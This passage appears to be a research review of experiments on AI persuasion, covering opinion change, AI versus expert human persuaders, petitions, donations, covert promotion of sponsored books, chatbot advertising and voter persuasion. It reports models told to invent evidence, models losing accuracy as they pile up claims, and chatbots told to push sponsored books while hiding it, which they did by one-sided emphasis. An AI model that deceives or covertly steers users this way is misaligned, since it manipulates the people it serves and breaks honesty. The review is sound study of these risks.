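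### Why accuracy fell

Overall, the automated check rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the most persuasive settings were usually less accurate:

- With the information instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.
- That version was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 one, as well as more persuasive.
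- The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

Fine-tuning on successful conversations did the reverse. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion.

One possible reason is that false claims are more persuasive, so whatever makes a model persuasive also makes it say more false things. Another is that the false claims are a side effect of making so many claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests that models run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. A model may know five solid statistics about facial recognition, and if it tries to provide 25, it will have to fill in the rest with less reliable ones.

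The evidence favours the second explanation, though not strongly. The researchers told the largest Llama to make up evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not a significant change. This experiment was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found that, among settings with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. That is a correlation, and it could miss a modest benefit from lying. In the conspiracy experiments, however, limiting GPT-4o to accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting the theories. Lying may help more when few facts support a position, which is less often the case with policies that real parties defend.

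The fact-checkers who validated the automated method reviewed 198 messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is unclear how well the method works on other models. GPT-4.5's accuracy under the information instruction was 56% in the second experiment and 72% in the third, an unexplained difference about as large as some of the effects in question. Still, accuracy fell under the information instruction in both experiments.

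The researchers estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, instruction, reward model and personal data. They used software to pick the 500 conversations whose settings were predicted to be most persuasive, without giving it the results of those conversations. Opinions moved by 15.9 points in these conversations, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about 16 were accurate and seven (30%) were inaccurate. The overall average was 5.6 claims, of which about five were accurate and one (16%) was inaccurate.

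## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The 77,000-person experiment compared models with each other and with a neutral chat, so it couldn't show whether a skilled person would have done better. For a few years, other studies mostly found that people and models were about equally persuasive, though the people were seldom experts and many studies used static messages.

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, report experiments from late 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models' messages raised Americans' support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points, and messages by ordinary people raised it by 3.4. The models' messages raised support for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points and people's messages raised it by 2.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

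A year later, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's messages against messages written by eight political consultants. GPT-4's were two to three points more persuasive on average, but the advantage came from positions associated with the American right, such as the claim that US elections are rigged. All eight consultants were Democrats, and they may have been bad at arguing for things they didn't believe.

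In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human crowd workers try to influence, through conversation, people taking a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader had to argue for one of them, right or wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion. People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 when they argued for the wrong one.

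Claude's lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, because people grew more resistant to its arguments for wrong answers. If someone stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over human persuaders, although that comparison used participants from two separate experiments.

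In *This House Debates AI*, the largest Llama 3.1 model did about as well as experienced debaters, with a win rate of 51.2% in 100 debates against 20 of them. But the raters judged who had debated better, which isn't the same as changing someone's mind.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This average combines very different comparisons, so it doesn't establish that AI and people are equally persuasive. Seven of the 12 comparisons used static messages, five of them from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. About three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. AI seemed to do better against people in conversation once Hölbling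 and colleagues adjusted for the model and the subject, but fitting six coefficients to 12 results, as they did, can easily produce spurious patterns. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Finding better human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance. Their first three studies tested persuasion on ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. The persuader always argued for the proposal, and nobody told the people being persuaded whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

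The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders. The first was a representative sample of British crowd workers. The second was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who competed in a four-round tournament over three weeks. The third was a group of competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the ten proposals that every persuader had to use. The fourth group worked for a British fundraising firm, and its median member had had about 10,000 conversations with members of the public.

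Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, calculated as £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI's. The average bonus was about £8.50, compared with £15 for matching the AI. The four best persuaders in each group except the first also won between £250 and £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
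|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI side consisted of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all told to use many facts, the instruction that had worked best in the 77,000-person experiment. Together they moved opinions by about 12.9 points.

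Selected laypeople were 2.5 points more persuasive than random ones, and debaters with years of competitive experience were only about one point more persuasive than the selected laypeople. The canvassers did no better than the winners of the online tournament, although they had far more experience and much higher pay. Having to type may have held the canvassers back, since they normally talk to people.

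AI led significantly on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The lead was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to a proposal at the start and 3.7 among those who were fairly supportive. Supporters had less room to move on the scale, which may explain part of this difference. In the first two studies, somewhat fewer people dropped out of conversations with the AI than with humans, but the AI still led when the researchers allowed for the worst bias this could have caused.

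### Could one brilliant person have beaten it?

A group average can hide an exceptional individual, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies, counting debaters twice if they returned for the second. None of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average in those studies.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first study, and each random layperson about eight, so the individual estimates are very noisy. To deal with this, the statistical method pulls each estimate towards the group average, which would also make an exceptionally persuasive person look more ordinary. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were nominally significantly better than the AI. The researchers point out that chance alone would produce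 about 16. But that figure assumes that everyone is exactly as good as the AI, and if most people are worse, chance should produce fewer. The experiment could therefore have missed a handful of people who are as persuasive as the AI. Such people are clearly rare, though, and a campaign would struggle to hire enough of them.

### Coaching the debaters

Board game players have improved by studying the AI systems that beat them. To test whether the same would happen in persuasion, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 came. They spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI. The tool let them chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

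The debaters did change their style. Their messages became 19% longer, and their fact-checkable claims rose by 54%, from about three per conversation to between four and five. The AI made about 37 per conversation.

The debaters' persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped. AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 6.0 figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI's results from the first study.) Since the debaters gained only one point, about half of the 1.9-point drop seems to come from the AI doing slightly worse in the second study.

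### Holding the AI to human speed and length

In the first study, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words. The AI replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words. The second study therefore included a restricted AI, which the researchers tried to limit to about 92 seconds and 51 words per reply.

The delay was easy to add, but language models are bad at writing to a set length. The researchers dealt with this by changing the requested length every day. If E is the target average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the conversations already collected, the length to request next is

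ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose the target is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations. The next request is for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If the model complies for the remaining conversations, its final average will be 51. Individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one (2.8 to 5.5). The researchers randomly assigned people to one AI or the other, so the restrictions must have caused the drop in persuasiveness.

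Even a tie is impressive, because by then the debaters had done about 16 hours of paid preparation on proposals they had chosen themselves and had practised for about seven hours. The AI needed only a set of instructions. But the result also suggests that the AI's advantage over experts came from how much it could write, not from better insight into people.

### What the drop from 37 claims to 12 explains

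The restrictions cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Based on three pieces of evidence, Hackenburg and colleagues think this is the main reason the AI became less persuasive. That would fit the link between the number of claims and persuasion in the 77,000-person experiment.

With the restrictions, people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how enjoyable the chat was and how well they felt understood fell by only six or seven. Groups of persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, and the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. When the researchers compared human conversations with unrestricted AI ones and adjusted for the number of claims, the AI was no longer significantly more persuasive.

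These results don't settle the matter, because speed, length and number of claims all changed at once. By a rough calculation, the unrestricted AI would write about 2,060 words in a typical seven-turn conversation, or 56 for each claim, while the restricted AI would write about 360, or 30 for each claim. The restricted AI therefore had fewer facts and less room to explain why each one mattered. People also had to wait a minute and a half for each of its replies, and may have stopped paying attention.

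The number of claims alone does not easily explain the tie with the debaters. The coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and the restricted AI made about 12, so the AI should have won if only the number mattered. When the researchers included the restricted AI in their adjusted comparison, people were 1.4 points ahead of AI at the same number of claims, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. Perhaps debaters choose better facts or use each one more effectively.

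The 89% figure also comes from only a handful of group averages, and world champions differ from random crowd workers in other ways besides the number of facts they type. The AI's tone could also matter. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, but Liu and colleagues found only weak evidence that length explained its success. Words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally", predicted compliance more reliably than length did.

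Testing the restrictions separately would help explain AI's lead over experts. Letting an AI reply instantly but limiting it to 51 words would show the effect of length. Having it write 294 words with only one or two claims per reply would show whether the facts persuade people or just the amount of text. Until then, the safest conclusion is that AI's lead comes from writing a lot very quickly, and that the number of facts is probably a large part of the reason.

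### Five to ten months later

When the researchers followed up five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its advantage over human persuaders must have mostly disappeared too. The AI could still be 4.6 points ahead of the debaters only if the debaters' conversations had ended up pushing people the other way.

In the 77,000-person experiment, about 36% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The effect of the 2024 conversations about conspiracy theories showed no significant loss after two months. The studies differ in their models, subjects and timing, so these figures don't form a single decay curve. One plausible reason for the difference is that people seldom hear more about the particular evidence behind their conspiracy theory, but keep hearing about immigration or the monarchy from the news and their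 friends.

This makes timing very important for a campaign, because a conversation in spring would do little for an autumn vote. A campaign could talk to the same people again shortly before the vote, but the experiment can't show whether a second conversation would restore the effect, because no persuadee discussed the same proposal twice.

### Typed conversations with paid strangers

Debaters and canvassers usually persuade people by talking, so text is a poor medium for them. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds come to about 34 words a minute, while ordinary speech runs at around 150. If AI wins by producing more words, people should do better in spoken conversation, where an AI can't usefully talk much faster than they do. A canvasser on a doorstep can also see when someone is losing interest. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political videos were only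 slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening added nothing to persuasion over video. It therefore isn't safe to assume that speaking would let people match the AI, though the results from text conversations don't rule it out.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. The experiments show that AI beats an expert whom the listener has never met, which is the right comparison for a fundraising call. They didn't test AI against a colleague or a sister, who can draw on years of trust and bring the subject up again next week.

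The persuadees were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to a conversation about politics. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes, in which the AI might send 2,000 words of argument. Most people would stop reading a campaign text message of that length long before the end. A canvasser's skills include getting someone to stop and listen, but neither side had to do this in the experiment. The AI's lead of 5.9 points over canvassers therefore applies to conversations that have already begun, and it may overstate how well AI would do at the whole job of canvassing.

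### Who gains from a better persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence, the first of which is through money. Large companies, campaigns and governments already spend heavily on persuasion, often with modest results. If they get the best systems first, or can run them on a larger scale, the same spending buys more influence and their advantage over everyone else grows.

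The second way works even if everyone has equal access. Suppose both sides in a referendum use the same company's model, and the company decides, through training and rules, what the model will argue for. If the model refuses to make one side's case, or makes it a bit worse, the company has influenced the vote without running a campaign. The conspiracy experiments showed that models differ in what they will argue for, since GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote theories that its competitors promoted readily.

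The main counter-argument to the first argument is that AI makes persuasion affordable to more people. At £140 an hour, 14 minutes of a canvasser's time costs about £33, while a commercial model can write its side of the same conversation for pence. Small charities, activists and people who have to represent themselves in court can therefore afford something more persuasive than the champion debaters they could never hire. Voters might also be better informed if the AI's facts are right. In these experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so.

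But persuading people also includes the cost of finding those willing to listen. The AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the debaters, whereas one campaign can easily reach ten times as many people as another. Advertising, contact lists and popular apps still cost money, and cheap models don't change who owns them. Small groups would probably gain most where they already have an audience, such as a judge who has to read their argument or supporters who come to their website.

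Another hope is that rival persuaders will cancel each other out, which is reasonable if they reach the same people with equally good systems. If one chatbot moves a voter 13 points towards a proposal and another moves the voter 13 points back, the voter ends up where they started, perhaps knowing more about the subject. The effects won't cancel out if one side reaches people the other doesn't, and because they fade, the side that speaks last before a vote may have an advantage. These experiments can't show how fully the effects would cancel out even under good conditions, because nobody heard competing persuaders argue both sides of a proposal.

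Neither counter-argument does much to address the power of the companies that build the models. If both campaigns depend on the same slanted model, their efforts won't cancel out, however cheap it is. Competition between developers helps, and so do open models, which a campaign can run without anyone's permission. But a campaign has to notice the problem before it can switch. It would easily notice a refusal, but detecting that a model argues one side two points less persuasively takes an experiment with thousands of people.

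## Getting people to sign petitions, give money and buy

Most of the experiments so far measured people's stated opinions, but a campaign or a charity usually also wants them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation with AI could get British adults to sign real petitions. They collected 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026, from 14,779 people in total.

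### What counted as a signature

Participants first rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. One petition, by the civil liberties group Liberty, opposed facial recognition. Others called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs or for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Participants then chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling.

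After the conversation, everyone could say whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go on to a signing page, where they had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. This matters because people don't always do what they promise, as the 2019 donation dialogues showed.

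The conversations raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second used newer models, some different petitions and instructions written specifically to get people to act, so it isn't clear which of these changes caused the larger increase.

Effects on giving were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the persuaded group gave 8p more on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. They could also earn money for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times at 3p a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. In the second experiment, participants decided where to send 25p, and the share who chose the petition's sponsor rose by 6.1 percentage points.

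In the second experiment, signing also rose more than support for the petitions did. Support rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 points.

The experiments had no group that read an ordinary written appeal or talked to a human campaigner. The control group hadn't discussed the petition at all, so some of the increase may come from just hearing about it. The researchers found effects similar to or larger than those in other randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassing, though those other experiments varied a lot.

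### Eight strategies with similar results

The second experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants.

| Strategy | What the model does | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Uses any of the other seven as it sees fit | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helps the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Asks for agreement to more and more specific statements, ending in a pledge | 20.6 |
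| Emotional activation | Uses vivid images and injustice to arouse empathy and outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describes the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Gets the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact information | Gives evidence of what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
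| Issue information | Gives facts and evidence about the issue itself | 16.2 |

Chance alone would not easily explain the differences between strategies, but the ranking near the top is uncertain. With 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on the difference between any two could be as much as 4 points. Even the worst strategy had about two-thirds of the best one's effect.

Opinions depended much more on the strategy. The effect on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and the strategies that had no detectable effect on support still got people to sign.

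### Facts changed opinions more than they produced signatures

The instruction to give information about the issue made models most persuasive in the 77,000-person experiment. In the second petition experiment, it was again the best at changing opinions but the least effective at producing signatures. (The paper's abstract says that all eight strategies beat it at producing signatures, but it was one of the eight.) In the first petition experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection from 200 other prompts, but the two raised signing about equally, by 12 and 13 points.

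A likely reason is that most of the other strategies were about the act of signing. A plan for when to sign gives nobody a new reason to oppose facial recognition, but it may help someone who already opposes it to act. The results for different groups fit this explanation. The effect on opinions came mainly from people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing came mainly from those who had.

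Suppose one participant's support rises from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale. This large shift adds to the average change in opinion, but the participant is still only neutral and has little reason to sign. Another participant starts at 6, stays at 6 and signs because someone asked, which adds a signature but no change in opinion. Supporters also have less room to move up the scale, but the researchers checked and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern.

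For a campaign, changing people's opinions and getting them to act are separate jobs, which political scientists call persuasion and mobilisation. A chatbot that is mediocre at persuasion may still be good at mobilisation. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss most of such a chatbot's effect on people who already agree with its message.

### What a correlation near zero can show

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot versions that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three types of instruction, and across the resulting 15 versions the correlation between the two effects was r = 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was significant.

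Correlations from so few points are very imprecise. A standard way to get an approximate 95% interval is to convert r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The results therefore rule out a near-perfect match between the two effects, but a moderate positive relationship would fit both experiments, and a strong one would fit the second.

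Noise makes the problem worse because it pulls correlations towards zero. In the second experiment, chance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the strategies' effects on signing, judging by the researchers' test for differences between them. The share may well be higher in the first experiment, which had only about 430 people per version. If all 15 versions were equally good at collecting signatures, the correlation would be close to zero however much opinions mattered.

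The correlation also compares versions of a chatbot, not individual people, so changing people's minds could still affect whether they sign. Within each version, the people who came to support the petition may well have been the most likely to sign it.

The results on learning are more informative. In the first experiment, versions that participants said taught them more also changed opinions more (r = 0.87) but didn't produce more signatures (r = −0.15). By the same method, the interval for opinions starts at about 0.65 and the one for signing ends at about 0.39, so they don't overlap even with only 15 points. Learning and opinions were both measured by survey ratings, which may make them look more closely related than they are. But the comparison based on random assignment of the information instruction supports the same conclusion, and the researchers had preregistered that comparison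 for the second experiment.

A developer or regulator can't assume that the chatbot that changes opinions most will also be best at getting people to act, though the two effects may still be related.

### Raising money for Save the Children

The final study comparing AI and human persuaders was about donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the fundraising firm whose staff had already lost to AI at changing political opinions. The researchers chose Save the Children because the firm knew it well, having raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The task closely resembled the 2019 dialogues about the same charity, but this study had a control group.

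The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

| Persuader | Rise in the share of the bonus donated (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Each point is worth a penny per person, so the AI raised about 15p more per conversation than a canvasser did. The share of people who gave something was six percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

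Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about. The largest gap was in helping people make a concrete plan to give, although the AI was instructed to explain the impact of donations. People who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation highly, so these ratings are weak evidence of which technique worked.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The AI's lead was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of the original 14.7-point lead remained.

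The fading of a persuasive effect matters less for donations than for opinions, because the charity keeps the money people have already given. It would matter for a charity that relies on repeat donations. AppcoUK's past donors had given about £36 each on average, and it is much easier to decide what to do with a £1 survey bonus than to part with £36 of one's own money.

### Steering people towards sponsored books

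Companies have an interest in using AI to persuade people to buy things, too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. Of the books they saw, software had randomly marked a fifth as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

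Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which searched the catalogue and recommended books.

| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
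| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of the participants who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

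Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the models to persuade added 34.4 points, and the five models didn't differ significantly. When the models hid the persuasion, they toned down their sales talk and lost about 20 points.

The models praised sponsored books and talked down the others. They gave books without a sponsor more caveats and duller descriptions, and wrote 67 fewer words about each. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this one-sided treatment, which predicted their choice better than any form of praise did. This is a correlation, since the models adapted what they wrote to each shopper. The models rarely made outright false claims about sponsored books. They misled people mostly through what they emphasised, like the imaginary chatbot in the street-closure example.

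Disclosure didn't clearly help. The warning and labels were associated with a drop of 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. A rough interval runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so a moderate benefit is possible. The researchers collected the labelled conversations about three weeks after the unlabelled ones, so this comparison is less reliable than those within a single experiment. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to what the chatbot told them. That would fit Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that a label made no difference unless people also saw the chatbot's instructions.

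At the end, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though the average book cost $7.40. They can't have cared much about their choice, which probably made them easy to steer. When participants learned which books had sponsors, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group.

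The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas someone buying a laptop would probably read some reviews first. On the other hand, a real advertiser would match products to shoppers instead of picking them at random, which could make the steering more effective.

### Advertising in chatbots

Chatbots now carry advertising. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By the end of August the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads covered 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers.

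These ads differ from the sales talk in the book experiment. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, surveyed the main assistants as of May 2026. ChatGPT showed labeled ads below its replies to some users of its free and cheapest plans. Microsoft's Copilot also placed ads below its replies, with a sentence explaining how each ad related to the conversation. Google showed ads around and sometimes within the AI summaries in its search results. Meta could use people's chats with its AI to choose ads for them on its other apps. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of ads.

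Qiu and Mei found no public evidence that any company was selling influence over the text of the replies. In ChatGPT, the system that picks the ads is separate from the one that writes the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), and the ads aren't supposed to affect the reply. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, searches for matching ads, and has a language model suggest candidates.

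Today's ads are therefore closer to the neutral chatbot that put sponsored books first, which had little effect, than to the chatbot behind the 61% figure. But a company could switch from the first kind to the second by changing its chatbot's instructions, which users can't see. Researchers have already designed auctions in which advertisers would bid to influence a reply as the model writes it.

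Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the change in the probability that someone is recommended or chooses a product x:

influence = P(x, with the intervention) − P(x, without it)

Salvi and colleagues could measure this because they ran both versions and chose the sponsored books at random. An outsider sees only the version the company runs. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether it would have done so without a sponsor.

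In December 2026, Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to build ads for the Gemini app that would draw on several messages in a chat, according to Horne's *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (2026). Dergarabedian's *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (2026) attributes the plan to slower growth in Google's existing advertising business.

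If a chatbot favours sponsors, users may be able to counter this by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently encouraged it. When the user added a short request for a table, ten open models recommended the sponsored option about 47 times less often on average, and two OpenAI models stopped doing so entirely. A table makes it harder to leave out the cheaper flight or describe it in half a sentence. But the tests involved no real shoppers, and most people in the book experiment never suspected that they needed a defence.

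## Conversations with voters, and the 2026 campaigns that tried them

Most voters have a settled preference long before an election, so a vote should be harder to change than a decision to sign a petition. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters in three countries talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

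In the US experiment, participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, such as healthcare or integrity, and wrote about their views on it. Then they exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to support Harris or Trump. One AI agent decided whether a reply needed a web search, a second ran any search and a third wrote the reply.

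| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups (points) | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |

The three experiments had no neutral control group, so these gaps are differences between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved preferences by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the US effect at two to three points and call it larger than the average effect of political advertising. But experiments on advertising usually have a neutral control group, so 1.4 points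 is the fairer comparison.

The US effect was probably small because people already knew what they thought of Trump and Harris. Participants' first rating and the chatbot they were assigned accounted for 94% of the variation in their final rating, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. Opinions changed much more on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues used a control conversation there for people with strong views. Strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more favourable after talking to a chatbot that supported legalisation (6.0 to 23.7), though there were only 99 of them.

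### Opponents, supporters and what was left a month later

In the US experiment, the chatbots changed preferences mainly among people who had favoured the other candidate. Among people who already favoured the chatbot's candidate, they raised the stated likelihood of voting. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one, and the corresponding difference for Harris supporters was almost the same. The researchers had told the chatbots to treat supporters and opponents differently, so some of this pattern may come from the instructions. The Canadian experiment found no significant overall effect on likelihood of voting, and the Polish experiment found one only among supporters of the liberal candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski.

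About a third of the US effect remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. Lin and colleagues estimated this share from three ratings per person: t₀ before the conversation, t₁ just after it and t₂ at the follow-up. They fitted

t₂ − t₀ = a + b × (t₁ − t₀) + c × t₀

where b is the share of the immediate change that lasted. The method assumes that a change caused by the chatbot lasts as well as a change with any other cause. Someone who was already drifting towards Trump that week would raise b without any help from a chatbot. Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this problem but gives a less certain answer. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points likelier to say they would vote for Harris (0.4 to 5.5), while the difference in support for Trump was 0.04 points. So something probably lasted, but "a third" is a rough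 figure.

### Facts, and which side had the more accurate ones

Telling the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence cut the gap by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. Telling them not to personalise their arguments made no significant difference in Poland, the only country where the researchers tried it. Both results fit the 77,000-person experiment, although banning facts may also make a chatbot worse at arguing in general, as it would a person.

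Lin and colleagues used a search model from the company Perplexity to rate the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. Their regression implies that the opening message averaged about 88 when the chatbot supported Harris and 53 when it supported Trump. By the last message, the averages were about 92 and 83. Vargiu and Nai note that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries.

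Some of the low scores reflect one-sidedness more than error. A message defending Trump's support for school choice got 20, partly because it left out the criticism that such policies take money from public schools. A message praising Harris's transparency got 0 for being "subjective and heavily biased". The researchers checked the model against professional fact-checkers, but they used news articles, which contain more checkable claims than a speech about someone's character. The difference between the two sides is probably real, though its size depends on what counts as inaccurate.

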